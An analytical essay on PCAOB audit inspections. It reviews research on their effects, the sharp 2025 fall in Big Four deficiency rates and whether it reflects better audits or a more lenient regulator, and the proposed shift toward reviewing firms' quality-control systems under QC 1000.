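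The companies' accruals, the parts of profit that depend on estimates and timing instead of cash, became more reliable soon after the inspection. Long-term debt rose by 11.5% and investment by 10.9%, but only after the report came out. The published version, *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019), concentrates on reports that found no deficiencies. After such a report, the auditor's clients raised extra outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets.

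Investors seem to react to inspections of American auditors too. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) compared companies that inspections reached at different times, and found that share prices responded more strongly to surprises in reported profits once inspections had begun. In *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues looked at auditors with so few clients that investors could guess which company an inspection report was about, and found that those companies' shares rose after clean reports and fell after critical ones.

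These reactions give companies a reason to want an auditor with good inspection results, but they don't prove that the audits are better. A clean report on a small firm may cover only a handful of engagements, so a high share of the firm's other audits could still be bad. Lenders who react strongly to such a report may trust it too much.

### Criticism of internal-control audits

Auditors of larger American companies also give an opinion on the client's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate. An adverse opinion means the auditor found a serious weakness. Adverse opinions became rarer between 2005 and 2009, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. In 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on this part of the audit.

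DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, examined whether audit firms issued more adverse internal-control opinions after inspectors criticised their work. Their sample was 13,933 internal-control opinions for 2010 to 2013, of which 409 were adverse. They compared each firm with itself over time and removed changes that affected all firms in the same year. When inspectors found internal-control deficiencies in 2.7% of a firm's inspected audits, the predicted chance that a client would later receive an adverse opinion was 2.0%. When inspectors found deficiencies in 38.5% of them, the chance was 5.2%.

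DeFond and Lennox found little sign that criticised firms issued more adverse opinions simply to placate their inspectors. The firms issued more adverse opinions to companies that turned out to have misstated their accounts, and the increase did not fall disproportionately on companies with no known misstatement. Inspectors were no more lenient afterwards towards firms that had issued many adverse opinions. Audit fees also rose at the firms inspected every year, which suggests that auditors did more work as well as issuing more adverse opinions.

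The result could still partly reflect changes at the clients. If controls at one firm's clients deteriorated, inspectors might find more bad audits of controls and the firm might issue more adverse opinions, even if inspections had no effect. There are also far fewer independent cases than 13,933, because eight firms issued 94% of the opinions. However, criticism of other parts of the audit did not predict more adverse opinions, as it might have if firms had become more pessimistic in general. The study is some of the best evidence that PCAOB inspections improve American audits. DeFond and Lennox, who published it in the *Journal of Accounting Research* (2017), noted that earlier research had generally found little evidence of improvement.

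### What auditors do after passing or failing

The PCAOB's public reports don't name the clients whose audits it inspected, so outside researchers usually can't follow a particular audit. Daniel Aobdia could, because the PCAOB hired him as a research fellow and gave him its confidential data. *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (Aobdia 2018) compared audits that failed inspection, audits that passed and audits that were not inspected.

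After a serious finding, total hours on that client's next audit rose by 9% relative to uninspected audits, and partners' hours rose by 20%, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018). These figures cover the eight largest firms from 2008 to 2013. Two years after the finding, the client was less likely to have to restate (correct) its published accounts. The improvement was largest when inspectors had also criticised the firm's quality control. Partners' time is the most expensive, so the 20% rise is hard to explain if the findings were only quibbles about documentation, as some firms had claimed.

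Hours also rose on uninspected audits run by the same partner or the same office. Even a small increase on each of these audits can add more hours in total than the increase on the inspected audit. If audits are of similar size, an extra 1% on nine other audits adds as many hours as an extra 9% on the inspected one.

Auditors put in less effort after a clean inspection. Audit quality dropped the next year, and hours dropped the year after. Inspectors had passed 72% of the audits they examined, so if the 28% that failed each received 9% more hours, an average cut of 3.5% at the audits that passed would cancel the gain. That calculation leaves out the spillover to uninspected audits, and Aobdia thinks the net effect of inspections is positive.

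The decline has two plausible causes. A team that has just passed is less likely to be inspected again the next year, so the threat of inspection is weaker. It has also learned that its work was good enough, and perhaps better than it had to be. Making selection more random would restore the threat, but teams would still know that they had passed comfortably. Firms that specialised in the client's industry did not reduce their hours or quality, probably because their clients were paying for work above the minimum.

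Part of each change might have happened without inspections. Suppose a team rushes an audit because two people have left. Inspectors are more likely to fault that audit, and the team's hours will probably recover the next year even without an inspection. Similarly, an audit that passes may have received unusual care in a good year. A return to normal would then look like improvement after a failed inspection and relaxation after a successful one. The spillover is harder to explain this way, though an entire office could have been short of staff.

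Audit firms' own internal inspections show a similar pattern. Aobdia and Petacchi found, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, that teams can often predict these inspections and put extra effort into the audits that the firm then selects. The extra effort makes a good rating more likely, and the accounts seem to improve somewhat that year. Effort falls back after a good rating. Internal inspections can therefore make a firm's audits look better than they usually are.

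PCAOB inspections are supposed to be harder to predict, and partners at large firms have told researchers that they can't tell which of their audits will be chosen. But outsiders have since predicted many of the choices. In *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, Aobdia, Li, Ramesh and Shen used records of which company filings the PCAOB's computers had opened on the SEC's website between 2007 and 2016. To check that these searches reflected inspections, they looked at audit firms on the three-year inspection cycle. For these firms, searches rose by 61% to 132% in inspection years, according to George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025). A criminal trial transcript also gave them the names of 40 KPMG clients that the PCAOB had selected.

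A model that used only public data came close to identifying which Big Four clients the PCAOB inspected. The PCAOB tended to react to conspicuous events such as a restatement, a change of auditor or the departure of the chief financial officer. The departure of a chief executive made no apparent difference. The PCAOB inspected the very largest companies almost every year. A large firm could build a similar model to guess which of its other clients were unlikely to be inspected, although the PCAOB also picks some clients at random, which would limit the reliability of those guesses.

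### Findings, restatements and audit quality

Company accounts are wrong more often when inspectors find that the audit was bad, but the connection is weak. Of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025, only one led to a restatement, according to the Center for Audit Quality, and the yearly number has been in single digits recently. Some investors regard a deficiency as material only if it leads to a restatement, according to research for the Center cited by NACD, an association of company directors.

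The profession cites numbers like these to argue that most findings matter little to investors. The argument has some merit, but most accounts are right even when the auditor has skipped a test. And because inspectors can't examine the client's books, an error comes to light only if the auditor or the client goes back and finds it.

Restatements predict findings somewhat better. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia studied 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012, of which 27% had a serious finding. Audits of companies that restated were about 11 percentage points more likely to have a finding. This is little help to an investor. Suppose that 5% of companies restate, and that inspectors fault 38% of their audits and 27% of the others. A company whose audit failed inspection would then have a 6.9% chance of restating, compared with 4.3% for a company whose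 audit passed.

In this example, inspectors passed 62% of the audits behind accounts that turned out to be wrong. The auditors may have done some of these audits properly, because a good auditor can miss a well-hidden error. In others, the error was probably in a part of the audit that inspectors did not read.

The choice of audits to inspect does not seem to predict restatements either. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* found no association between the inspections inferred from the model and later restatements, although the PCAOB's wider search activity did predict them modestly. The inspectors may have been choosing audits whose problems were already public, or they may have chosen well and the inspections prevented restatements.

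Audit quality is hard to measure because correct accounts can come from a careful auditor or from a competent and honest client. Researchers can't see the auditor's work, so they use signs such as restatements, unusual accruals and profits just above zero, all of which also depend on the client. In Aobdia's data, the public measures together explained only 6% to 15% of the variation in inspection findings. Aobdia's later paper, *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, compared fifteen such measures with the results of both PCAOB and internal inspections and found that only three agreed with both.

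Aobdia found more deficiencies in audits where the auditor warned that the client might fail, although researchers often treat such warnings as a sign of a tough auditor. The warnings may instead be a sign of weaker audits. Auditors may do less work once the warning has protected them from lawsuits, or failing companies may keep poor records. These warnings are one of Lamoreaux's three measures. The other two also improved, so the result does not depend on the warnings, but the evidence is weaker than three separate confirmations would be.

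The measures also give conflicting pictures of the general state of auditing. The PCAOB's deficiency rate for all inspected firms reached 46% in 2023. But Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) found in *The State of Audit Quality* that rates of material misstatement had been fairly low since 2007, relative to a common benchmark of 5%. Of the 20 audit committee members they interviewed, 19 said that audit quality in the market was strong. The high deficiency rate and the low misstatement rates could both be accurate if many auditors gather too little evidence about accounts that are mostly correct.

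### The fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate

In August 2026, the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms. The table gives each firm's deficiency rate and the number of audits inspected, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% of 56 | 14% of 63 | 5% of 64 |
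| EY | 37% of 59 | 28% of 64 | 5% of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% of 58 | 20% of 64 | 13% of 64 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% of 57 | 16% of 64 | 9% of 64 |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% of 29 | 60% of 30 | 34% of 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% of 28 | 48% of 27 | 33% of 27 |

The main argument for suspicion appeared on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. According to the post, the odds of the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 arising by chance were 1 in 14,000, and the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 17% in 2025, or 14% if the trend starts in 2023. A trend through two or three points is a weak guide, but the actual rate of 8% is well below both projections. If the expected rate was 14%, random draws would give 8% or less under 1% of the time.

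Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the post suggests that the regulator changed. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. In July 2026, a law firm told audit firms that there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and its penalties fell by half. However, the PCAOB had finalised most of the 2025 cases before its chair was forced out in July 2025.

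The report dates are the post's most specific clue. A year earlier, all the Big Four reports had the same date. This time, Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PricewaterhouseCoopers' June 12 and EY's July 22. A firm can contest a draft report before the board approves it, so the later dates might mean that PricewaterhouseCoopers and EY persuaded the board to remove findings. The post acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. The explanation also fits the results poorly, since Deloitte's rate matched EY's even though its report was dated two months earlier.

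The firms say their audits improved. EY attributed its result directly to a $1 billion investment in technology and people, and Deloitte credited its quality record and its use of AI alongside human judgment. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) reports that George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said in September 2025 that preliminary results were improving and that the firms' efforts seemed to be working. Both the firms and Botic had an interest in reporting improvement.

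But Botic described the fall before the new chair and another new board member took office in February 2026, so part of it had appeared before they could have removed any findings. Botic also said it was too early to tell how large the fall would be, so the board could still have made it larger. To bring the rate down from the trend to 8%, the board would have had to drop the serious findings for roughly 16 to 24 of the 256 audits.

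Inspection results for BDO and Grant Thornton improved as well, which counts against the idea that the PCAOB was protecting only the most influential firms. The improvement could reflect leniency towards all firms or better audits at all of them.

The post begins its series in 2022, when the rate was already high. The Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021 (Ho). The 2025 result looks less extraordinary against this longer record, but the rise up to 2022 also needs explaining. EY's rate rose from 21.4% in 2021 to 46.3% in 2022 (Brasseur, 2024), and it is hard to believe that its audits became twice as bad in a year.

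Audit firms have argued privately that the increase partly reflected inspectors citing minor errors they would previously have let pass, according to caalley's *Audit firms anticipate lighter US inspection regime* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. This is the blog's argument applied to different years. If inspectors can become stricter without any change in the audits, they can also become more lenient, so firms that attribute part of the rise to stricter inspectors can't easily take all the credit for the fall.

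PCAOB staff reported that the share of inspected audits with more than one serious deficiency also rose, from 9% in 2020 to 21% in 2022. That suggests isolated slips don't fully explain the increase. However, a stricter inspector would also find second and third deficiencies more often.

### Four influences on a single rate

A published deficiency rate depends on the quality of the audits and on three things that the overseer does. If we ignore mistaken findings, then

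R = p × k × s × t

Here p is the share of all the firm's audits that have a serious fault, and k is how many times more common such faults are among the selected audits. The third term, s, is the inspectors' sensitivity, and t is the share of the faults they notice that the published report presents as serious. The public sees R but none of these four quantities.

Suppose that 20% of a firm's audits are faulty, and that the audits selected for inspection are faulty twice as often as the firm's audits overall. If inspectors notice 60% of the faulty audits they inspect and the PCAOB reports 80% of those, the deficiency rate is 0.20 × 2 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 19%. If only audit quality changed, the firm would have to cut its share of faulty audits to about 8% to bring the deficiency rate down to 8%. The deficiency rate would also fall to 8% if audit quality stayed the same but the PCAOB reported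 only about 33% of the faulty audits that inspectors noticed.

The deficiency rate can fall sharply without a large change in any one factor. If all four factors fall by a fifth, the rate falls by about 60%, from 19% to just under 8%. Somewhat better audits, slightly easier selections, busier inspectors and a more cautious board could together cause a drop that none of them could plausibly cause alone. The firms may have improved while the PCAOB also relaxed.

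The PCAOB's 2025 inspection reports provide some evidence about k. They give the selection method for each firm's audits and the number of deficient audits that were risk-based selections. The table combines the figures from PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026).

| Deloitte and KPMG audits with serious deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
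| Risk-based selections | 20 of 85 (24%) | 21 of 96 (22%) | 11 of 96 (11%) |
| Random and target-team selections | 7 of 29 (24%) | 1 of 31 (3%) | 0 of 32 (0%) |

A shift towards random selection can't explain the fall in 2025 at these two firms, because inspectors chose 48 audits by risk and 12 at random at each firm in both years. They could still have chosen easier audits within the risk-based group. The PCAOB warns that the mix of audits and audit areas it inspects changes, so results are not necessarily comparable over time.

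The deficiency rate for the other selections fell a year earlier, from 24% to 3% in the 2024 inspections. A change that large would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The PCAOB published those results in March 2025, months before its chair was forced out. The timing is decent evidence that something other than the new leadership was already lowering the rate at Deloitte and KPMG. It is weak evidence for EY, which had the largest fall in 2025.

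Inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the 13 KPMG audits where they examined investment securities in 2023, two of 11 in 2024 and none of ten in 2025. The decline could mean that KPMG fixed one weak procedure or that inspectors stopped objecting to it.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A random sample drawn the same way each year would address selection bias. In 2015, James Doty, then the PCAOB's chairman, asked whether some random selection would help it judge how widespread deficiencies were (Whitehouse 2015). The PCAOB now randomly selects about 12 audits a year at each Big Four firm, which is too few to detect even a large improvement reliably. With 48 audits a year across the four firms, a real fall in the deficiency rate from 20% to 8% would be statistically significant less than half the time, compared with more than four times in five with 150. The PCAOB would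 also have to examine the same audit areas in the same way each year.

Even a perfect random sample does not separate p, s and t. If inspectors become more lenient, the deficiency rate will fall for random selections as well as for the others.

Blind re-review would show whether inspection results changed because the audits changed or because inspectors judged them differently. The PCAOB could take 60 audit files from the 2023 inspections and 60 from 2025, remove the firms' names and the original results, and give the files in random order to inspectors who had not seen them. If these inspectors fault the older files much more often, the selected audits improved. If they pass older files that earlier inspectors failed, and find as many faults in both years, the inspectors' standard has changed. If both sets of files came from randomly selected audits, the conclusion would also apply to the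 firms' ordinary audits.

Inspectors would need the files as they were before the original inspection, because auditors often add missing evidence after a finding. They might still guess the year from the client's figures, and they would have to apply the auditing standards in force at the time of the audit. At the rough cost of $160,000 per engagement estimated earlier, 120 files would cost about $19 million, or 5% of the PCAOB's revenue in 2025. That seems a reasonable price for finding out whether the PCAOB's best-known statistic is meaningful. A smaller trial would be a useful start.

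Publishing draft findings would take far fewer resources. The PCAOB could report how many suspected deficiencies its inspectors raised each year, how many reached the draft reports and how many remained in the final ones. If the board removed 20 findings in 2026 and two the year before, that would explain much of the fall. The board might have had good reasons to remove them, so readers would also need to see the arguments.

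The law keeps the drafts and the firms' responses confidential, but the blog points out that firms may show them to their clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee the audit. It suggests that those committees ask what changed between the draft and the final report, and that Congress demand the same documents. Drafts would reveal findings removed before the final report, but not faults that inspectors had stopped writing up. Someone would have to reread the audit files to find those.

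## Reviewing the quality-control system instead of the work

While outsiders argued about the 2025 results, the PCAOB was considering whether to rely less on reviewing audit files. Its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to focus on firms' quality control systems and use files mainly to confirm what they learn about those systems. A plan drafted by PCAOB staff could reduce baseline file reviews at a Big Four firm from 64 a year to as few as ten.

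### The case for examining the system

PCAOB Chairman Logothetis said in June 2026 that inspectors review a "non-statistical sample" of a firm's audits and then draw conclusions about its whole quality-control system, but do relatively little direct testing of the system itself (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*).

Aobdia (2016), in *Does the Organization and Culture of the Largest Audit Firms Influence their Audit Quality*, quotes an example from the PCAOB's 2007 report on Deloitte. Inspectors had found seven seriously deficient audits, and faults in eight, where teams had not properly tested estimates by the client's managers. They inferred that Deloitte's quality control might not do enough in this area. That inference was reasonable, but they could not tell from the files alone whether the teams lacked training, time or the nerve to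 challenge a client.

An inspector who examines a firm's quality-control system directly can also find faults that a sample of its work would probably miss. Suppose a firm uses a faulty procedure for auditing insurers in five of its 1,000 audits. A random sample of 64 audits has about a 28% chance of including any of the five. An inspector who reads the procedure may spot the fault without opening any audit files.

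Process review can also happen earlier than file inspection, which takes place only after the auditor has signed the opinion and investors may have acted on it. Logothetis gives the example of Marcum, an audit firm that the SEC and the PCAOB accused of firm-wide quality control failures, caused partly by growth beyond its capacity. These failures led to poor supervision and documentation in individual audits. An overseer who had checked whether Marcum had enough staff for its new clients could in principle have warned of the problem while those audits were still under way.

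Finally, process review puts pressure on the people who can remove the cause of poor work. The following week, in remarks accompanying the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, Logothetis said that faults in audits often result from too few staff, gaps in training or leaders who don't put quality first. The threat of a penalty won't much improve the work of a partner who has twice as many clients as one person can handle, but the managers who assigned those clients can take some away.

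### What QC 1000 requires

QC 1000, which takes effect on December 15, 2026, gives inspectors a more detailed benchmark for this kind of review. It replaces standards that the AICPA developed decades ago (Federal Register, 2024).

Under QC 1000, a firm starts with quality objectives, such as giving each audit to people with the skill and time to do it. It then works out what could stop it from meeting each objective and designs a response to each risk, perhaps a limit on how many clients one partner may have. It has to monitor whether the responses work, fix those that don't, and evaluate the whole system once a year. The PCAOB requires a report on that evaluation within 60 days of the evaluation date.

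The PCAOB adopted QC 1000 in May 2024, postponed it by a year in August 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), and amended it in September 2026 to cut costs and bring it closer to other quality standards.

Three of the amendments, which the PCAOB (2026) lists, affect how much a firm's account of its own system is worth:

- Large firms no longer need an "External QC Function", an outsider who would have evaluated the main judgments behind the firm's yearly verdict on itself.
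- A firm that finds a fault in one audit has to look for similar faults in others only if the fault left, or could leave, a conclusion unsupported or wrong.
- Firms that do no audits under the relevant rules no longer have to design a system for such audits.

The last change seems right. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce, who opposed the standard in 2024, pointed out that up to 60% of registered firms did no audits of public companies or brokers, so they would have been designing hypothetical systems. Nobody could have tested whether those systems worked.

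The loss of the external reviewer is harder to defend. Peirce had raised fair questions about the role, such as what would happen if the reviewer disagreed with the firm, but the Board could have answered them by defining the role better. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, one speaker at the Board's meeting said the proposal did not make an obvious case for removing the requirement, especially for firms with more than 500 public-company clients.

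### The staff's plan for inspections

The PCAOB (2026) posted the staff's plan in August, after meetings with the Inspections Modernization Council, a group of outside advisers. The Board allowed the staff to publish the plan but has not adopted it. Logothetis hopes to pilot inspections focused on quality control in 2027 and introduce them fully in 2028.

Under the PCAOB staff's plan, inspectors would first rate each firm's risk. They would consider its clients, including their size, their complexity and how often they restate their accounts, and its people and incentives, including pay, staff turnover and private equity ownership. They would also consider how well its quality control seems to work, and outside evidence such as earlier inspections, lawsuits and reports by short sellers, who bet that a company's shares will fall.

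Inspectors would then read the firm's documents about its system and test "key controls", probably including those over AI use, client acceptance, independence, training and workload. To test a workload control, for example, they might take a set of audits and check whether any partner exceeded the firm's limit and, if so, whether anyone acted on it. The risk rating would determine how much of this they did.

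| | Lower-risk firm | Higher-risk firm |
|---|---|---|
| Controls tested | Key controls, smaller sample | Key controls and others that look risky, larger sample |
| Reliance on the firm's own tests | Yes, with some re-performance | No |
| Baseline file reviews at a firm on the annual cycle | 10–25 | 25–60 |
| Baseline file reviews at a firm on the three-year cycle | 1–5 | 1–10 |

In both columns, inspectors would add targeted reviews of risky audits and look at further audits to test the controls. The total number of audits they open could therefore rise, as Logothetis has said. However, looking up a partner's hours in a file takes much less work than reviewing the audit.

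Only about 12 of the 64 audits that the PCAOB now inspects at a Big Four firm are chosen at random, so a smaller baseline need not mean less information about the firm's ordinary work. If inspectors find nothing wrong in 12 random audits, the upper 95% limit on the firm's rate of bad audits is 22%. The limit is 26% for ten clean random audits, 11% for 25 and under 5% for 64. The PCAOB would therefore learn more about ordinary work from a baseline of 25 random audits than it does now, but it would learn very little from ten audits chosen mostly for risk. The staff describe the baseline only as "random, traditional", and they asked the council whether selections should be mainly random, mainly risk-based or a combination.

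A mistaken low-risk rating could also go uncorrected, because inspectors would review fewer of the firm's audits. Suppose inspectors rate a firm as lower-risk because its documents are impressive, but 15% of its audits are bad and inspectors notice half of the bad ones they read. With ten random reviews, there is a 46% chance that they find nothing wrong, in which case the rating will probably stand. With 60 reviews, the chance of finding nothing wrong is about 1%.

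The staff also want to change how the PCAOB reports faults in audits. The current Part I.A would disappear, and the most serious grade, "Audit Failure", would apply when the auditor lacked evidence for an opinion and should do more work to support it. Some faults that now count as Part I.A would get the next most serious grade, "Improvement Required", so the published deficiency rate would fall even if nothing else changed. The PCAOB should grade each finding under both systems for a few years. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell whether audits got better or worse after the redesign.

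### Systems that exist mainly on paper

The main objection to process review is much older than QC 1000. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that as auditing spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked organisations' systems of control instead of what the organisations did. Organisations responded by producing systems that auditors could check. A school or hospital could then pass its audit and reassure the public without anyone finding out whether its teaching or care was good.

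The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had given an explanation twenty years earlier, in "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and that following those structures closely can get in the way of the work. An organisation can deal with this by keeping the structure for show, letting people work as they did before, and avoiding inspections that would reveal the difference. If this is right, overseers learn less from seeing that a firm has a formal system once they start rewarding firms for having one.

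Neither work measured how often this happens, and many controls do change what people do. But the PCAOB's *Analysis of satisfactory and unsatisfactory remediation determinations* describes clear cases that its staff saw among firms that were supposed to be fixing their quality control. One firm set dates for finishing audit planning, but most of its audits missed them. Another added an extra review before it signed its opinions, but there was no evidence that anyone followed up the reviewers' comments. A third offered training to the seven partners who review other partners' audits, and two attended. A reviewer who read only the policies would have given the first two firms credit for them.

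Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, is the best-known example of a firm that passed review with a bad quality-control system. Before the PCAOB existed, the largest accounting firms reviewed one another's quality control under a programme run by their profession, and in 2001 Deloitte reviewed Andersen. Deloitte concluded that Andersen's system gave reasonable assurance that its audits met professional standards, and Andersen announced the result in January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy.

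Logothetis argues for process review by citing Andersen, whose leaders had lost control of partners and local offices. Andersen had specialists at its national office to settle hard accounting questions, but the Enron team could overrule them, according to press accounts that Aobdia cites. The case is good evidence that quality-control systems matter, though it is also evidence that experienced auditors can examine a failing system and approve it.

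The Andersen review was not a pure process review, since the peer reviewers also read some audit files. Firms that took turns reviewing one another also had reasons to be lenient, and PCAOB inspectors are more independent. But the problem continued after Andersen, with firms that did deficient benefit-plan audits still receiving clean peer reviews.

Another of Logothetis's examples, the cable company Adelphia, also supports the critics. Adelphia's auditor had a procedure for identifying risky clients, and the firm followed it by flagging Adelphia and assigning a special partner to review the audit. The SEC alleged that this partner's involvement was not an effective check on the outcome. An inspector who tested whether the firm flagged risky clients and assigned reviewers to them would have found that it did both. The inspector would have had to read the audit itself to discover that the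 review was ineffective.

### Whether system findings predict bad audits

A process review can support a conclusion about a firm's audits only if the firm's quality controls affect those audits and inspectors can tell good controls from bad ones.

There is decent evidence that the way a firm supervises its local offices affects audit quality. *The Impact of National Office Governance on Audit Quality* compared local offices of the eight largest American firms from 2005 to 2019 by how easily head office could supervise them. The measures included distance, time zones and whether there was a direct flight. Clients of the offices that were easier to supervise were less likely to restate their accounts. The quality of a local audit office doesn't influence which routes airlines open, so these results are more convincing than a simple comparison of well-run and badly run offices. However, a new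 route may also signal a growing city with healthier companies.

Aobdia used the PCAOB's confidential criticisms of large firms' quality control to test whether inspectors can tell good systems from bad ones. *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies* (2020) reports that firms with more deficiencies did worse audits. An early version, presented in 2016, measured criticism by counting the words in the confidential part of each inspection report, which is crude but leaves little room for the researcher's judgment. When a firm received more criticism, its clients were more likely to restate their accounts and to report profits at or just above zero. Inspectors were also more likely to find serious faults when they examined that year's audits a year later. A fourth measure of audit quality, unusual accruals, showed no connection with the amount of criticism.

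Some kinds of criticism were much more closely linked to audit quality than others. Inspectors infer some quality-control defects from faults they find in individual audits, as they did with Deloitte's estimates. They identify others more by examining the firm from the top down, including its leadership, pay and choice of clients. The published study attributes the link with audit quality mainly to criticisms of how teams performed their audits, which inspectors draw from audit files. In the early version, both these criticisms and those of the firm's audit methods and training predicted restatements. Criticism of the "tone at the top" predicted neither restatements nor serious inspection findings.

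The most predictive findings about quality-control systems were largely findings about audits that inspectors had summarised at the level of the firm. This is a problem for a plan that might involve reading fewer files. Top-down findings may become more predictive when inspectors can use QC 1000 and spend more time examining the systems themselves, but the existing evidence doesn't show that they will.

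Even the overall result is less certain than its sample of 27,837 audits suggests. All of a firm's clients share the same criticism in a given year, so eight firms over ten years provide at most 80 separate values. The significance tests in the early version allowed for similarities between audits of the same client but not between audits by the same firm, so they probably overstate the result's precision.

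Firms that fixed more of the criticised defects did better audits. In the early version, the odds of a serious inspection finding were about 90% lower at a firm that fixed everything than at one that fixed nothing, and the odds of a restatement were about a third lower. The PCAOB decides both whether a firm has fixed its system and whether its audits are deficient, so a favourable opinion of the firm could have influenced both judgments. It does not decide which companies restate their accounts, so the restatement figure is easier to believe.

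System findings can also help explain why audits are bad. Aobdia's earlier summary of the research, *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies*, reports that firms with more organisational defects spent more hours on their audits but still did worse work. Firms with more defects in how teams performed their audits seemed to put in too little effort. An overseer who saw only bad files might tell both kinds of firm to work harder, but that would probably help only the second kind.

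Research on criticisms that the PCAOB has made public is less encouraging. In January 2019, the PCAOB published criticisms of KPMG's quality control from its 2014 and 2015 inspection reports because KPMG had not fixed the problems in time. Mullinnix, Cao and colleagues compared KPMG's audits from that period with those of the other Big Four firms and found no significant difference in quality. Even so, KPMG was more likely to lose clients after the publication, and the clients that stayed paid more for their audits.

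The KPMG study is weak evidence that system defects don't matter. Its comparison firms may have had similar defects and fixed them within the year, in which case the public never heard of them. The usual measures of audit quality are also so noisy that a real difference could easily go undetected. But the study shows that a published criticism of a firm's system is a poor indicator of the quality of that firm's audits, at least as outsiders can measure it.

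Published criticisms also arrive too late to help most clients. Ho reports in *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row* that the PCAOB waited until March 2025 to release its criticisms of EY's quality control from the 2020 inspections, the third year of inspections in a row to lead to such a release. In the meantime, EY had the highest deficiency rate of the Big Four in both 2023 and 2024. We would expect this if the criticisms were accurate, but one firm proves little, and EY's rate fell steeply in the 2025 inspections. The law gives a firm 12 months to fix its problems, and according to the staff's slides, the PCAOB has then taken between four months and three years to decide whether the firm has fixed them. Meeting the staff's target of four to nine months would make the criticisms much more useful.

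### Relying on the firm's own tests

An overseer can use a firm's own tests to decide where to look. Logothetis argued for this in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), and said this approach could lead the PCAOB to inspect more audits. The risk is small, because inspectors still read the files and reach their own conclusions. They would need to keep choosing some audits at random, or a firm could steer them away from a bad audit by rating it safe.

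Accepting the firm's tests in place of the inspectors' own is much riskier, and the staff's plan would partly allow it at lower-risk firms. The staff asked the council whether independent testing is necessary, and the evidence suggests that it is.

In 2012, PCAOB inspectors examined three BDO audits that the firm's internal inspectors had already reviewed. The internal inspectors had rated two of the three unsatisfactory, so they were willing to give bad ratings. But according to the report that Aobdia quotes, they had missed six serious deficiencies in areas they had reviewed. If the PCAOB had relied on their results, it would have known that two of the audits were poor, but not how poor, and it would have passed the third.

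Aobdia and Petacchi found that teams can also prepare for internal inspections. In an earlier summary of that research, in *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality*, Aobdia adds that the extra effort improved the client's accounts only at firms whose internal inspections the PCAOB considered effective. At other firms, much of the extra effort probably went into excessive documentation. If the PCAOB relied on internal inspections at those firms, it would be counting the extra paperwork as evidence of quality.

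The results suggest that some firms' tests deserve more trust than others. But the PCAOB finds out whose tests are reliable partly by inspecting the same audits itself. If it stops doing this at a firm with a good record, it may not notice when the firm's testers become careless. The firm would also have a new reason to evaluate its own system leniently, since the PCAOB staff's risk factors include that evaluation, and a lower risk rating means fewer file reviews.

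The staff's safeguard is to repeat some of the firm's tests, and it works better the more tests they repeat. Suppose a firm tests 100 uses of a control and reports no failures, although the control failed in ten of them. If inspectors repeat ten tests chosen at random and recognise every failure they see, they have a 67% chance of catching at least one. If they repeat 25, the chance is 95%. They have to include tests that the firm reported as passes, because repeating only the reported failures would never reveal one that the firm missed.

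Timing is another difficulty, because firms can now choose the date of their yearly evaluation. In the staff's example, the PCAOB's inspection year ends on August 31. A firm that evaluates its system as of September 30 doesn't have to report until late November, so inspectors couldn't use the result until the following year's inspection. By then, the people or procedures that the firm tested may have changed.

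### Testing the link on actual files

Evidence about a firm's quality-control system supports conclusions about its audits only as far as someone has tested the link on actual audits. Suppose inspectors rate some firms' systems as good and others as poor, then read a random sample of audit files from both groups. If 10% of the audits are bad at the firms with good ratings and 30% at the others, the ratings help predict the quality of thousands of audits that nobody opened. If the figure is 20% in both groups, the ratings don't help, however carefully the inspectors studied the firms. The same is true of hospital accreditors' procedures and an AI developer's safety process.

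Logothetis wants engagement reviews to "corroborate" what inspectors learn about a firm's quality-control system, but the reviews also have to be able to contradict it. If inspectors find a weak control over estimates and then choose files with difficult estimates, they will probably find faults, but they won't know whether firms with strong controls have just as many. To find out, they need random files from both the firms they think are good and the firms they think are bad.

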